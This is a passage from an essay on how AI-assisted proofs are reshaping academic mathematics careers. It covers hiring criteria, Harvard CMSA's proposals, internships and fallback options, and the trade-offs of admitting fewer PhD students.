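Hiring committees could list in this year's job advertisements the activities they think will remain valuable, and reward candidates for them. Harlev, a PhD student at Cornell, asks them to do this in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026). Harlev had used AI to solve a significant problem in queueing theory, then spent three weeks with an adviser finding a clearer proof. Partway through, Harlev began to worry that somebody else would publish first. Authors who take this extra time will be at a disadvantage as long as committees reward the first proof more than the clearest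 one.

Harvard CMSA suggests that applicants could submit explanatory videos or statements about how they communicate mathematics. It also wants committees to credit independent proofs and partial progress even when AI has produced overlapping results. This would protect students whose projects AI overtakes. For now, departments might even accept research statements without future plans.

These changes could help committees choose better, but they don't create posts. AI can also help produce the new materials. Slijepcevic wrote the letter to young mathematicians with Claude's help, and openly shared the conversation. Harvard CMSA admits that its proposals may temporarily increase the burden on faculty, who would have to read and watch the new materials.

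Departments could do more for students by improving their fallback. Harvard CMSA recommends internships, joint appointments, and leave policies that make it easier to move between universities and other employers. In the first example, raising the value of leaving from 50 to 60 cuts the chance of success a student needs from 40% to 25%, without adding any research posts. Internships take time away from research, and companies that are hiring fewer beginners may not offer many. A funder could pay for internships and not count the time against students when they apply for fellowships.

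Departments could also admit fewer students. If 400 graduates compete for 100 posts, their average chance of getting one is 25%. Cutting graduates to 250 would raise it to 40%. Ranade objects that even if society wanted only great mathematicians, it would have to train tens of thousands of people to find them, just as professional basketball depends on school and neighbourhood teams. With fewer places, departments would have to guess which applicants will become exceptional before the applicants have had much chance to show it. They would also train fewer people to teach, apply mathematics and understand what AI produces.

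Ranade's argument is a reason for the public to pay for more training than the research job market needs, but not for an individual student to accept poor odds. A department that wants to keep a large PhD programme for the good of mathematics could at least publish what happened to all its recent graduates and give students the time and money to prepare for other work.
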